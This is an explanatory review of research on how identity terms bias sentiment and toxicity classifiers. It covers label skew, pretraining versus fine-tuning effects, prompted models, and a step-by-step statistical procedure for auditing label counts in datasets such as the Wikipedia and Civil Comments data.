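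Labels like these indicate the direction of sentiment fairly well but its strength poorly. In a dataset with only positive and negative labels, random mistakes would also shrink a skew instead of creating one. If raters reversed 10% of labels at random, the negative share among term A's reviews would fall from 80% to 74%. Where "neutral" is an option, a rater's attitude to a group can much more easily affect the counts without looking like an error.

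The final *NEPSEE* benchmark leaves out the 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed about polarity, a third of those they had both labelled. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline cases in which a bias towards a group would be easiest to find.

Agreement also depends on the material. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), ten people rated each sentence in a sentiment benchmark from 1 to 7, and fifteen rated each sentence in a toxicity benchmark. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. In *NEPSEE*, it was 0.625 for sentiment. Toxicity labels are probably less reliable than sentiment labels on comparable sentences, which is a reason for some caution about the identity gap in Civil Comments.

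Texts that express mixed feelings are especially hard to label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that language models matched human labels on 92% to 95% of statements from film reviews, and that most of the mismatches contained both praise and criticism. A person labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, but two models labelled it negative. A text about a happy couple whose neighbours shun them is also mixed, so labels may be least reliable for some of the texts that matter most here.

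High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because annotators who share a prejudice will agree. Gardner and colleagues similarly point out that hiring more annotators averages out individual quirks but not the biases of a whole society. Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that similar amounts of disagreement across three emotion datasets could come from different sources, such as overlapping categories or annotators who apply a label more broadly than others.

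### Telling the readings apart

A dataset may have all three problems at once, but each reading predicts something different if researchers go back to the texts.

| Check | If collection caused the skew | If labelling caused it | If usage caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters label the same texts with the group's name hidden | Skew stays | Skew shrinks | Skew stays |
| Raters label a random sample of texts that contain the term | Skew shrinks | Skew stays | Skew stays |
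| The original raters label copies with another group's name | Labels stay | Labels change | Labels stay |

Relabelling takes the least work of these checks. With 100 texts, the margin of error on the negative share is at most about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a skew as large as term A's. Hiding the name matters because new raters may share the old ones' prejudices, and it also matters when models do the relabelling. The four models that Wang and Song tested on hate speech had balanced accuracies of at least 0.953 against the reference labels on the main test set, but swapping the group still changed some of their classifications.

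To test the effect of collection method, researchers need two samples from the same source, one drawn at random and one found by searching, with the same raters for both. Comparing existing datasets is less informative because they can also differ in size, topic and labelling rules. In *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification*, Park (2018) found much less gender bias in abusive-language classifiers trained on one dataset than in those trained on another, but any of these differences could be responsible.

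Having people label copies of sentences with the identity term swapped also directly tests whether the association is spurious. If careful raters give "My gay neighbour brought us a cake" and its swapped copy the same label, a classifier should too, whether the skew came from collection, labelling or usage. The ordinary substitution test then checks whether the classifier does.

An invariance test checks that a classifier's score stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as swapping "gay" for "straight". A classifier that gave every text the same score would pass, so *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) pairs invariance tests with sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. For example, swapping "awful" for "lovely" should change the score.

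## Which source decides when a pretrained model is fine-tuned

Deleting the tweets that mention age removed almost all of the age gap from Díaz and colleagues' word-count classifier. Most of Jentzsch and Turan's pretrained models still favoured the male versions of film reviews after fine-tuning on reviews with no gendered words. The results don't conflict, because the word-count classifier had no pretraining. But neither study altered what a pretrained model had learned before fine-tuning it, so neither shows how much associations from pretraining matter once the model has also learned from labelled examples.

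### Changing the model and changing the data

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed both sources. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, neither of them sentiment classification. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies. Pronouns had been removed from the biographies, but the researchers knew which had originally used "he" and which "she". The second was toxicity classification, using Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments and 50 identity terms.

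They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. For occupations, they checked before fine-tuning how likely RoBERTa was to put "she" rather than "he" into sentences such as "___ is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier recognised the occupation in women's and men's biographies. For toxicity, they had RoBERTa complete sentences such as "gay people are ___" before fine-tuning and used a sentiment classifier to score how negative its 20 most likely words were. After fine-tuning, they compared the toxicity classifier's false positive rate for each identity term with its overall rate.

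Reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce it afterwards. In the occupation task, the researchers applied SentDebias, an algorithm that removes the gender component from a model's word representations. RoBERTa's preference for one pronoun shrank, but after fine-tuning the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise the occupation of male surgeons as that of female surgeons. Even when the researchers applied SentDebias at fifty times the standard strength, the model's biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unaltered model.

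The researchers also trained models from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The resulting biases still correlated with the original ones at 0.93 for occupations and 0.64 for toxicity. The toxicity figure is hard to interpret because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%. Only about one comment in ten is toxic, so a model that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 90% of the time. Some of the ten training runs averaged here presumably failed to learn the task.

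To compare the two sources, Steed and colleagues ran a regression across the identity terms and the altered models. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a term's mentions that are toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. A rise of 0.1 in the negative sentiment of RoBERTa's completions, which they consider large, was associated with a 3.7% higher rate. The gap was much wider for occupations. A 10-point rise in the share of biographies with "she" was associated with a 6.5% higher recognition ratio, while reducing the pronoun preference by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

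They conclude that the fine-tuning data explains most of the bias. Their tables support this for occupations. In the unaltered model, the pronoun preference explains 3% of the variation in bias, and adding the share of biographies with "she" raises that to 50%. For toxicity, the corresponding step raises the explained share from 7% to 29%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

In the toxicity results, too, pretraining matters more than the headline comparison suggests. The 3.7% comes from pooling several altered versions of RoBERTa, including some with random noise added to their word representations. In the unaltered model the two coefficients are almost equal, at 0.59 for negative sentiment and 0.65 for toxic mentions. If the link with pretraining arose only because the pretraining and fine-tuning text contain the same prejudices, controlling for toxic mentions should weaken it.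 Instead, the pretraining coefficient rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59. With a second measure of bias in the pretrained model, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29, so the evidence is mixed.

### How both corrections can fail

If the task data matters so much, changing it should help. For occupations, Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The biases afterwards had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. For toxicity, they removed either the toxic mentions of each identity term or all mentions, and did the same for a model without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between the terms' biases after each change and those of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

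| Mentions of identity terms in the task data | Pretrained | Not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 1 (the reference) | 0.64 |
| Toxic mentions removed | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All mentions removed | 0.93 | 0.09 |

This kind of correlation measures only whether the terms kept their order and relative spacing, so it would stay at 1 even if every bias halved. However, Steed and colleagues report that the pretrained model's biases did not shrink much either.

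The original pattern disappeared only when the model had neither pretraining nor the original mentions. Either source alone was enough to roughly produce the pattern, so removing only one had little effect.

A classifier that adds up word weights can behave in the same way. Suppose half the texts are toxic overall, 80% of those containing term A are toxic, and the other words in those texts carry no information. Training will bring A's weight to ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 from any starting point, so setting it to zero beforehand doesn't change the result. If A never occurs in the task data, its weight stays at its starting value, whether that is zero or 1.39 from earlier training.

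A simple word-count classifier can't explain the result of removing toxic mentions, though. After the removal, every remaining comment with "gay" is harmless, so such a classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of harmlessness, but RoBERTa's pattern of bias hardly changed.

Steed and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa model classified a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. They suspect that the model relies on what it learned from pejorative uses of identity terms on the web. If pretraining has given "gay" a representation similar to those of common insults, then fine-tuning on comments with those insults can lead the model to treat "gay" as toxic too. Harmless comments containing "gay" may do little to correct this if the model can already classify them correctly from their other words.

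Balancing the biographies has a different weakness, because having equal numbers of male and female surgeons does not make their biographies alike. The pronouns were already gone, so the classifier must have responded to other differences between men's and women's biographies.

In the slides for their conference talk, Steed and colleagues recommend carefully curating the data for both pretraining and fine-tuning, though the paper's title is easy to misread as advice to ignore pretraining.

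### Skewed topics in sentiment data

Some evidence suggests that a pretrained model also learns from skewed labels in a sentiment task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on reviews and compared its accuracy on texts that did and did not mention a topic, such as colour in reviews of shoes. They then fine-tuned it again after removing every review that mentioned the topic but did not have the topic's usual label.

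The measure is positive if mentioning the topic shifts the model towards better ratings and negative if it shifts the model towards worse ones. With two labels, it is the gain in accuracy on positive texts when they mention the topic, minus the corresponding gain on negative texts.

| Topic | Label kept | Original data, points | Only one label kept, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | Negative | 2.11 | −3.77 |
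| Shoes: colour | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 |
| Shoes: style | Positive | 11.56 | 13.74 |
| Films: acting | Positive | 3.70 | 8.69 |
| Films: comedy | Positive | 2.51 | 5.14 |
| Films: music | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 |

The pretrained model was the same throughout, and the bias moved in the direction of the new skew in five of the six cases, all except music. The changes were mostly modest for such an extreme skew, probably because reviews contain plenty of other evidence about sentiment. The topics are not identity terms, and a model may have weaker prior associations with shoe colours than with religions.

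### Nineteen Bengali datasets and two models

In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Dipto Das, Shion Guha and Bryan Semaan directly compared how datasets and pretrained models affect sentiment classifiers' treatment of identity terms. They found 19 Bengali sentiment datasets, averaging 16,415 labelled texts each, from sources such as social media, news sites and online shops. They produced 38 classifiers by fine-tuning two models on each dataset: mBERT, pretrained on 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, pretrained specifically on Bengali.

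They ran a substitution test on all 38 with the Bengali Identity Bias Evaluation Dataset (BIBED). It has 25,396 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, 11,724 that differ in religion (Hindu or Muslim) and 13,528 that differ in nationality (Bangladeshi or Indian). Another 8,834 pairs signal nationality through vocabulary. Bangladeshis usually call water *pani*, for example, and Indian Bengalis usually call it *jol*. For gender and religion, the dataset also has unpaired sentences with names and family words typical of each group.

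Changing one such word, from *pani* to *jol*, lowered one mBERT classifier's score for "Water is an important element of the environment" from 0.98 to 0.11 out of 1.

The researchers counted a classifier as biased if it gave one group significantly higher scores and did so reliably across smaller samples of the test sentences:

| Identity | More classifiers favoured | Fewer classifiers favoured | No consistent bias |
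|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male: 23 (61%) | Female: 9 (24%) | 6 |
| Religion | Muslim: 23 (61%) | Hindu: 9 (24%) | 6 |
| Nationality | Bangladeshi: 19 (50%) | Indian: 10 (26%) | 9 |

The pretrained model made some difference to how often a bias appeared. Across the three kinds of identity, mBERT produced a consistent bias in 51 of 57 cases and BanglaBERT in 42.

### Did the dataset set the direction?

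The fine-tuning dataset alone does not determine which group a classifier favours, because mBERT and BanglaBERT sometimes favoured different groups after fine-tuning on the same data. Both favoured Indian identities when trained on the dataset labelled D18, and both favoured female identities when trained on D19. With D1 and D6, however, mBERT favoured female identities and BanglaBERT favoured male ones. With D15, mBERT favoured male identities and BanglaBERT favoured female ones, and the two models also differed in which religious identity they favoured.

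In Das, Guha and Semaan's tables, the mBERT classifier trained on D2 labelled Bangladeshi sentences positive more often than Indian ones in all ten parts of the test set, but the BanglaBERT classifier trained on D2 labelled Indian sentences positive more often in nine of the ten. This contradicts their further claim that D2 always leads to a preference for Bangladeshis.

Matching the results for every dataset gives the following counts. The last column is the number of matches expected if the directions under the two models were unrelated.

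| Identity | Same direction | Opposite directions | No consistent bias in at least one model | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Nationality | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |

Of the 37 pairs with a clear direction under both models, 25 matched, compared with about 22 expected by chance. The expected number is high because most classifiers favoured the same groups. If nearly every mBERT classifier and nearly every BanglaBERT classifier favours men, for example, most pairs will agree whatever the datasets contain. The result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of dataset influences the direction.

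The 12 reversals can't all be attributed to pretraining either. Das, Guha and Semaan trained each combination once and tested it on ten parts of the test set, which shows how much the result varies between sentences but not between training runs. In Jentzsch and Turan's experiment, small biases could change direction in what looked like ordinary variation between runs. Training each of the 38 combinations from several random starting points would show how many of the reversals are real.

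An earlier audit with the same test sentences found a different pattern for gender. Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, tested 13 Bengali sentiment tools from GitHub and the Python Package Index, most of them built with simpler methods. Five favoured female identities and four favoured male ones, so the test sentences don't make every classifier favour men. For religion, four tools favoured Hindus and five favoured Muslims.

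For nationality, ten of the 13 tools favoured Bangladeshis and two favoured Indians, the same lean as in the later study. Bias in the training data could explain this, but so could the test sentences. BIBED's sources include Bangladeshi laws and the country's national encyclopedia. One sentence describes *Nolok* as a 2019 Bangladeshi romantic comedy, and replacing "Bangladeshi" with "Indian" makes it false. A classifier may score the changed sentence differently because the combination of words is unusual, even if it has no bias about either group.

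*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. It swaps politicians' names in sentences from real texts, but first removes any sentence with an event, title or relationship that could identify the original person.

### Labels or scores

The share of classifiers found to be biased depends heavily on whether researchers compare scores or labels. Das, Guha and Semaan found bias in 84% of classifiers for gender, 84% for religion and 76% for nationality when they compared scores. (The paper gives 85% for gender and religion because it adds up rounded figures.) When they compared the positive and negative labels, the shares were 24% for gender, 32% for religion and 24% for nationality.

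Small gaps in score rarely change a label. The comparison of labels was also less sensitive because it used a chi-squared test, which ignores the pairing of the sentences.

They recommend scores for a more vigilant audit. That makes sense for finding a bias, but not for judging its size. The paper's measure of size is unclear. Its formula should give an average difference between scores that run from 0 to 1, but the published values run from 1.6 to 180, so they are probably sums. If each sum covers a tenth of the test pairs, the typical difference is between 0.02 and 0.03 for all three kinds of identity, which is close to the average gaps Kiritchenko and Mohammad found.

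### Developers and missing label counts

Das, Guha and Semaan also asked whether classifiers tend to favour the groups their datasets' developers belong to. They found no significant relationship for gender (*p* = 0.77), religion (*p* = 0.27) or nationality (*p* = 1.0). The earlier audit of 13 tools also found no significant relationship among the seven tools whose developers gave their backgrounds (*p* = 0.23, 0.15 and 0.66).

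These results provide very little evidence. Developers of only 12 of the 19 datasets answered the survey, which left 24 classifiers, two from each dataset. Women had developed at most three of the 12 datasets. No developer was Indian or exclusively Hindu. Without Indian developers to compare with the Bangladeshi ones, the *p*-value of 1.0 for nationality is uninformative.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives label counts for each identity term, which is a more important gap for the question of label skew. D18 might have mostly positive texts about Indians, or no texts about them at all. The datasets also differ in size, topic, dialect and labelling method, any of which could affect a classifier's scores. The study can show that classifiers trained on different datasets have different biases, but not that skewed labels cause the differences.

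For each of the 19 datasets, the researchers could easily calculate the label skew for words such as "Hindu" and "Muslim" and check whether it predicts which group the classifiers favour. If it did for both mBERT and BanglaBERT, that would be good evidence that the bias comes from the task data. If the classifiers favoured Muslims even when the labels were balanced or skewed the other way, pretraining would be the more likely source.

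### Prompts without labelled examples

When a user gives a large model an instruction but no task data, any bias can come only from the model's earlier training or the wording of the instruction.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that Steed and colleagues' result does not carry over to prompted models. In their main task, a model decides which of two people, each named by occupation, a pronoun refers to. They measured how much more often the model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", and averaged the size of the differences. They then compared the biases in the model's ordinary continuations of the text with those in its answers to a multiple-choice prompt.

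For four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation was at least 0.94. In question-answering tests, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

High correlations are unsurprising here because prompting, unlike fine-tuning, leaves a model's weights unchanged, and the researchers used the same sentences for both measurements. They were running nearly the same test twice on the same model. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal link.

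They also compared two of the models, Mistral and Falcon, with their versions from before instruction training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. The biases before and after this training had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average size of the biases fell from 41% to 34% for Mistral and hardly changed for Falcon, so most of the gender pattern was in place by the end of pretraining.

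The bias was much stronger in ambiguous sentences. For Llama 3 8B, it averaged 49% when the pronoun could refer to either person and 7% when the grammar allowed only one. If the same holds for sentiment, an identity term should affect a prompted model's output mainly in neutral or ambiguous texts.

Current models still make errors in hate speech detection that depend on the group mentioned. Wang and Song found that two models, Hy4 and DeepSeek, were more likely to miss hateful statements about women, with gaps of 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but treated the same sentence about women as a personal dislike.

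Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigrants, and adding it increased Hy4's gap for statements about them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's output gave this omission as the reason.

Researchers had already found the weakness concerning women in fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021. Prompted models still have it, so one badly labelled dataset is unlikely to be the cause. The common source could be the general texts that all such models learn from. It could also be a widespread habit of treating hostility towards women as a private matter, which could affect both the texts and the labels.

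### Skewed examples in the prompt

Many users add a few labelled examples to the prompt to show the model what they want, which is called few-shot prompting. These examples are task data, and their labels can be skewed like any others. The model's weights don't change, so any effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

The same amount of overall label skew can have a large effect in one direction and almost none in the other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a language model accepted or rejected answers to questions on two test sets. When three quarters of its examples were labeled "yes", it accepted 86% and 83% of the answers, while people accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. When only a quarter were labeled "yes", it stayed within 1.5 points of the human rates.

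Zhou and colleagues tested topic skew in sentiment prompts by giving GPT-3.5 eight labelled reviews per prompt. In the skewed prompts, the four reviews that mentioned a topic such as food all had that topic's usual label, and the other four had different labels. In the balanced prompts, the labels were evenly distributed. The skewed prompts produced more skewed predictions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that so few examples create only a weak shortcut, which is consistent with the examples competing with everything the model learned earlier. The result may not hold for newer models, since GPT-3.5 is old.

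More capable models may be better at finding such shortcuts. In one task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the examples had correct answers but contained a misleading pattern. Smaller models answered almost at random, while larger ones picked up the pattern and consistently got the test questions wrong.

Sivakumar and colleagues varied the examples by gender stereotype. In their pronoun task, they gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 examples whose answers followed stereotypes, went against them or were mixed:

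| Examples in the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with the model's bias in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| 100 that follow stereotypes | 30.6% | 0.97 |
| 100 that go against stereotypes | 20.6% | 0.92 |
| 100 mixed | 18.3% | 0.91 |
| 100 that go against stereotypes, mostly for the most biased occupations | 15.1% | 0.91 |

The examples changed the size of the bias a good deal but left its pattern across occupations mostly intact. The average bias in the last row is little more than half of what it was without examples, yet the correlations are high. Sivakumar and colleagues emphasise the correlations and take them as evidence that bias persists whatever the examples. The mixed examples also lowered accuracy on the clear sentences from 95% to 83%, perhaps because the right answer to some of those examples was "Unknown".

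Ordinary examples can introduce unintended bias. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without examples, the models showed almost no racial gap, but only because they were guessing. With examples, accuracy rose and a racial bias appeared in every model. Its size depended more on how the researchers chose the examples than on the model.

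The most important quantity for identity terms is group majority label bias, a model's sensitivity to the share of positive labels within each demographic group in the prompt. *BiasICL* (2025) defines the term in a study of models that classify images. None of these experiments measures it for sentiment.

Such a test would need no training. A researcher could write two prompts with the same number of positive and negative examples, with most of the texts mentioning gay people labeled negative in one and positive in the other. The model would then score neutral sentences with "gay" and "straight" under both prompts and under a prompt without examples. Any gap between the two terms' scores without examples would have to come from earlier training or the instruction, and the change in that gap between the first two prompts would show how much the skewed labels add.

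## What a dataset audit can detect

A dataset audit systematically counts the labels that go with each identity term or group in a dataset. Developers can do it before they train a classifier. The study of 19 Bengali datasets did not include such a count.

Counting the labels for each identity term can reveal skew even when the labels are correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, describes how Jigsaw checked the accuracy of its raters' labels for the toxicity classifier Perspective. The labels were correct, but users still found that harmless comments with identity terms scored as toxic. Jigsaw then counted the labels by identity term and found the skew. According to Google, most comments with terms for race, religion or gender had toxic labels. That looks exaggerated, at least for the Wikipedia comments behind Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Of the terms they list,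 only "gay" seems to have toxic labels on more than half of its comments.

### The procedure

An auditor can work through eight steps:

1. Choose the identity terms before looking at any labels. Include the terms that a substitution test would swap, such as "straight" as well as "gay".
2. Find the texts that contain each term. Match whole words, because "told" contains "old" and "Caucasian" contains "Asian".
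3. Count the labels of those texts, taking each text once however often it repeats the term.
4. Subtract the base rate from the term's share of negative (or toxic) labels. The result is the label skew.
5. Test whether chance could produce a skew that large.
6. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of terms.
7. Repeat the count separately for short and long texts.
8. Read a random sample of the texts for each term that stands out.

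### Thirteen terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms by hand and published figures for 13 terms. The figures give the share of toxic comments that contain each term and the share of all comments that do. An auditor needs the reverse, the share of comments with the term that are toxic. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

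The base rate of 9.6% comes from the researchers' general test set. They sampled that set from the same source as the training comments, so the base rate in the training data should be close to 9.6%.

The next step is to ask whether chance could explain the gap between 58% and 9.6%. The z-statistic divides the gap by the typical chance variation among *n* texts, where *p* is the term's toxic share and *p*₀ the base rate:

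z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

"Gay" appears in 0.5% of the 127,820 training comments, or about 639, which gives z = 0.48 / 0.0117 = 41. The table shows the same calculation for ten of the terms.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Comments with the term | Toxic share | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 639 | 58% | 41.2 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 256 | 38% | 15.6 |
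| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 77 | 48% | 11.4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 128 | 19% | 3.7 |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 51 | 24% | 3.5 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 895 | 12% | 2.8 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 26 | 19% | 1.6 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 767 | 11% | 1.5 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 38 | 6% | −0.7 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 38 | 3% | −1.3 |

An ordinary 5% test of a single term counts any z above 1.96 or below -1.96 as significant. Across 51 terms, that test would produce two or three false alarms even if no term had a real skew. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 3.3, which "white" does not reach, although it passes 1.96.

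Gardner and colleagues applied the same statistic to the 28,000 words of their inference dataset. Testing that many words at a 1% level requires a z of about 5, and "Muslim", at 3.7, would have fallen below that threshold. An auditor who picks a few dozen terms in advance can therefore detect smaller skews than one who scans the whole vocabulary, but will miss any term not on the list.

They compared each word with an even split between the labels, but an audit of label skew should use the dataset's own base rate. Compared with an even split, "Muslim" in the Wikipedia comments would have a z-score of −7.0 and look like a strong sign of a harmless comment. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) used the base rate for a dataset of common-sense statements, about 22% of which were plausible.

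The test also assumes that the texts are independent. If one user posts the same insult forty times, z will be too high, so auditors should remove duplicates first.

### Rounding and rare terms

The published percentages are rounded to one significant digit. Even so, the toxic share for "gay" is between 44% and 75%, far above the base rate. The result for "Muslim" is much less certain, because the 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the 0.1% anything from 0.095% to 0.15%. Its toxic share could be as high as 25%, or it could equal the base rate, which would mean there is no skew.

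The figures for the rarest terms are based on only a few comments. A base rate of 9.6% implies about 12,270 toxic comments in the training data. One comment is 0.008% of them and two are 0.016%, so the 0.01% for "bisexual" must be a single comment. "Transgender" appears in between 20 and 31 comments, five of them toxic, so its z-score is between 1.2 and 2.3. Whether it passes even the uncorrected test depends on the rounding.

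The z-statistic is unreliable for such small counts because it assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve. For "bisexual", an exact calculation gives about a one in nine chance of finding no more than one toxic comment among 38. Even if all 38 had been harmless, the result would not have been significant under the corrected test. For an excess to be significant, at least 12 of the 38, nearly a third, would have to be toxic. In a sentiment dataset with equal classes, at least 30 of 38 would have to be negative. Finding no significant skew for a rare term therefore rules out very little.

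### "Bisexual"

If skewed counts cause the errors, the terms with the highest toxic shares should have the highest false positive rates. Dixon and colleagues chart these rates on their template sentences for 50 terms. The chart begins with "queer", "bisexual", "transgender", "lesbian" and "gay" and ends with "Japanese" and "Middle Eastern", so it seems to be ranked from highest rate to lowest. If it is, "bisexual" has the second-highest rate, although only one of its training comments was toxic. "Muslim", whose toxic share is about twice the base rate, comes 29th.

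Across the ten terms in the table, the rank correlation between toxic share and position in the chart is only 0.27, but it rises to 0.62 without "bisexual". The counts are therefore somewhat useful as a warning, but they miss "bisexual", one of the worst cases.

Jigsaw's results for the first version of Perspective show a similar pattern. "Bisexual" and "heterosexual" had no excess of toxic comments, yet a harmless template sentence with one of these terms received a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence about another group 85% and 87% of the time, respectively. For "queer", which had a toxic share near one half, the figure was only 78%.

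The first of at least three possible causes is that the network treats similar words alike. If it started from GloVe vectors, "bisexual" probably had a vector close to those of "gay" and "lesbian" before training began. Whatever the network learned from 639 comments with "gay" would then carry over to "bisexual".

The scarcity that Dixon and colleagues suspect could also be to blame, since 37 harmless comments are very few.

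The harmless comments containing "bisexual" may be long, perhaps written by editors discussing how to describe someone in an article, while the template sentences are short. If so, the network might have learned little about the word in short texts.

Retraining with random vectors in place of GloVe would test the first explanation. If the false positive rate for "bisexual" then fell to that of other rare words, that would show the word's resemblance to "gay" was the cause. In the meantime, auditors can allow for this possibility by pooling related terms. About 49% of the comments containing "gay", "homosexual", "queer", "lesbian" or "bisexual" are toxic, counting a comment once for each of the terms it contains. This pooled rate would have been a much better warning about "bisexual" than the 3% rate for that word alone.

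### Splitting by length and reading by hand

Toxic comments tend to be short, so comment length can create a skew in the counts or hide one. Suppose that 20% of short comments and 5% of long ones are toxic, and the dataset has equally many of each, for a base rate of 12.5%. A term with no connection to toxicity that appears in 80 short comments and 20 long ones will have about 17 toxic comments out of 100, a skew of 4.5 points due entirely to length. Conversely, a term with a toxic excess in short comments and a shortage in long ones may match the base rate overall, but a classifier that is sensitive to length can still learn to treat it as toxic in short comments.

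If the dataset records who labelled each text, the auditor can also split the counts by annotator. Conversation AI notes that how toxic a comment seems may depend on both the annotator and the topic.

Reading a sample is the only step that can show whether the labels are right. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports an example in which Perspective labeled texts from a language model. "Gay" was in 4.1% of the texts Perspective flagged and 0.7% of all texts, so it was about six times as common among flagged texts, the same ratio as in the Wikipedia comments. One of the researchers read 50 of the texts and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear.

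With only 50 texts, the margin of error on the 32% is about 13 percentage points. Even a rough figure matters, because a developer who trained a new classifier on those labels would pass Perspective's own association on to it, and could not distinguish that association from real abuse by the count alone.

### What a list of terms misses

Many identity terms have other meanings. If nine in ten texts containing "old" are about bread or buildings and match the base rate, a 30-point skew in the remaining texts will appear as a 3-point skew overall. With a thousand such texts and a base rate of 40%, that is not statistically significant. The overall figure is the right one for a classifier that only counts words, because it can't tell the meanings apart either. A pretrained model often can, so an auditor needs to know the skew for each meaning separately.

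Names are hard to audit because most are rare. Pooling names that readers associate with the same group helps, but not with names that never occur in the training data. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, attributes a toxicity classifier's scores for names such as "DeShawn" to how it handled words outside its vocabulary. The vocabulary included all the typical names of white Americans. If a classifier treats all unknown words alike, a name can take on the label skew of misspelt insults and other rare words, even though an audit finds no examples of that name.

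An audit that searches for a list of terms such as "gay" and "lesbian" would also miss slang, and spellings such as "goin" that can signal a dialect. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collected harmless examples of queer slang and ran two toxicity classifiers on them. The Dolma classifier labeled 7.81% of the examples toxic, and HateBERT labeled 31.16%. Gay men's slang scored as most toxic on one classifier and bisexual women's slang on the other. One of the words was "cunty", a compliment in this usage, which the classifiers presumably treated as the insult it comes from.

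Writers can also describe a group without naming it. "My two mums came to the match" mentions a lesbian couple but contains no words from an ordinary list of identity terms.

### Asking people which groups a text mentions

Jigsaw's researchers avoided some of these limits by having people read the comments. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, crowdworkers read 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments and answered questions such as which genders a comment refers to, with 24 identities to choose from in all. They could recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", which a list of single words would miss. The researchers used earlier models to select some of the comments to ensure that enough of them would mention a group, so the counts don't come from a purely random sample.

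The team's notebook, *FATES Bias Analysis*, lists the number of comments for each identity and the share that are toxic. The z-statistics here use the notebook's base rate of 8.0%.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Toxic share | Skew, points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14,901 | 31.4% | +23.4 | 105 |
| Gay or lesbian | 10,997 | 28.4% | +20.4 | 79 |
| White | 25,082 | 28.1% | +20.1 | 117 |
| Muslim | 21,006 | 22.8% | +14.8 | 79 |
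| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% | +14.8 | 20 |
| Bisexual | 287 | 21.6% | +13.6 | 8.5 |
| Hindu | 580 | 10.5% | +2.5 | 2.2 |
| Christian | 40,423 | 9.1% | +1.1 | 8.1 |
| Physical disability | 82 | 7.3% | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a skew, not its size. The z-statistics for Christians and bisexual people are nearly equal, but one group's skew is twelve times as large as the other's. Ranking the groups by z would put white people first and bisexual people near the bottom.

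All 19 identities with at least 100 comments have toxicity rates above the base rate, including men, Christians and white people. Comments that mention any group seem to be toxic more often than comments about other things. The gap between two groups is therefore more relevant than either group's gap from the base rate if the concern is that a classifier will treat "gay" worse than "straight". The rate for comments about gay or lesbian people is 20 points above the base rate but only 6 points above the rate for comments about heterosexual people. The rates for Black and white people differ by 3 points, perhaps because many comments mention both.

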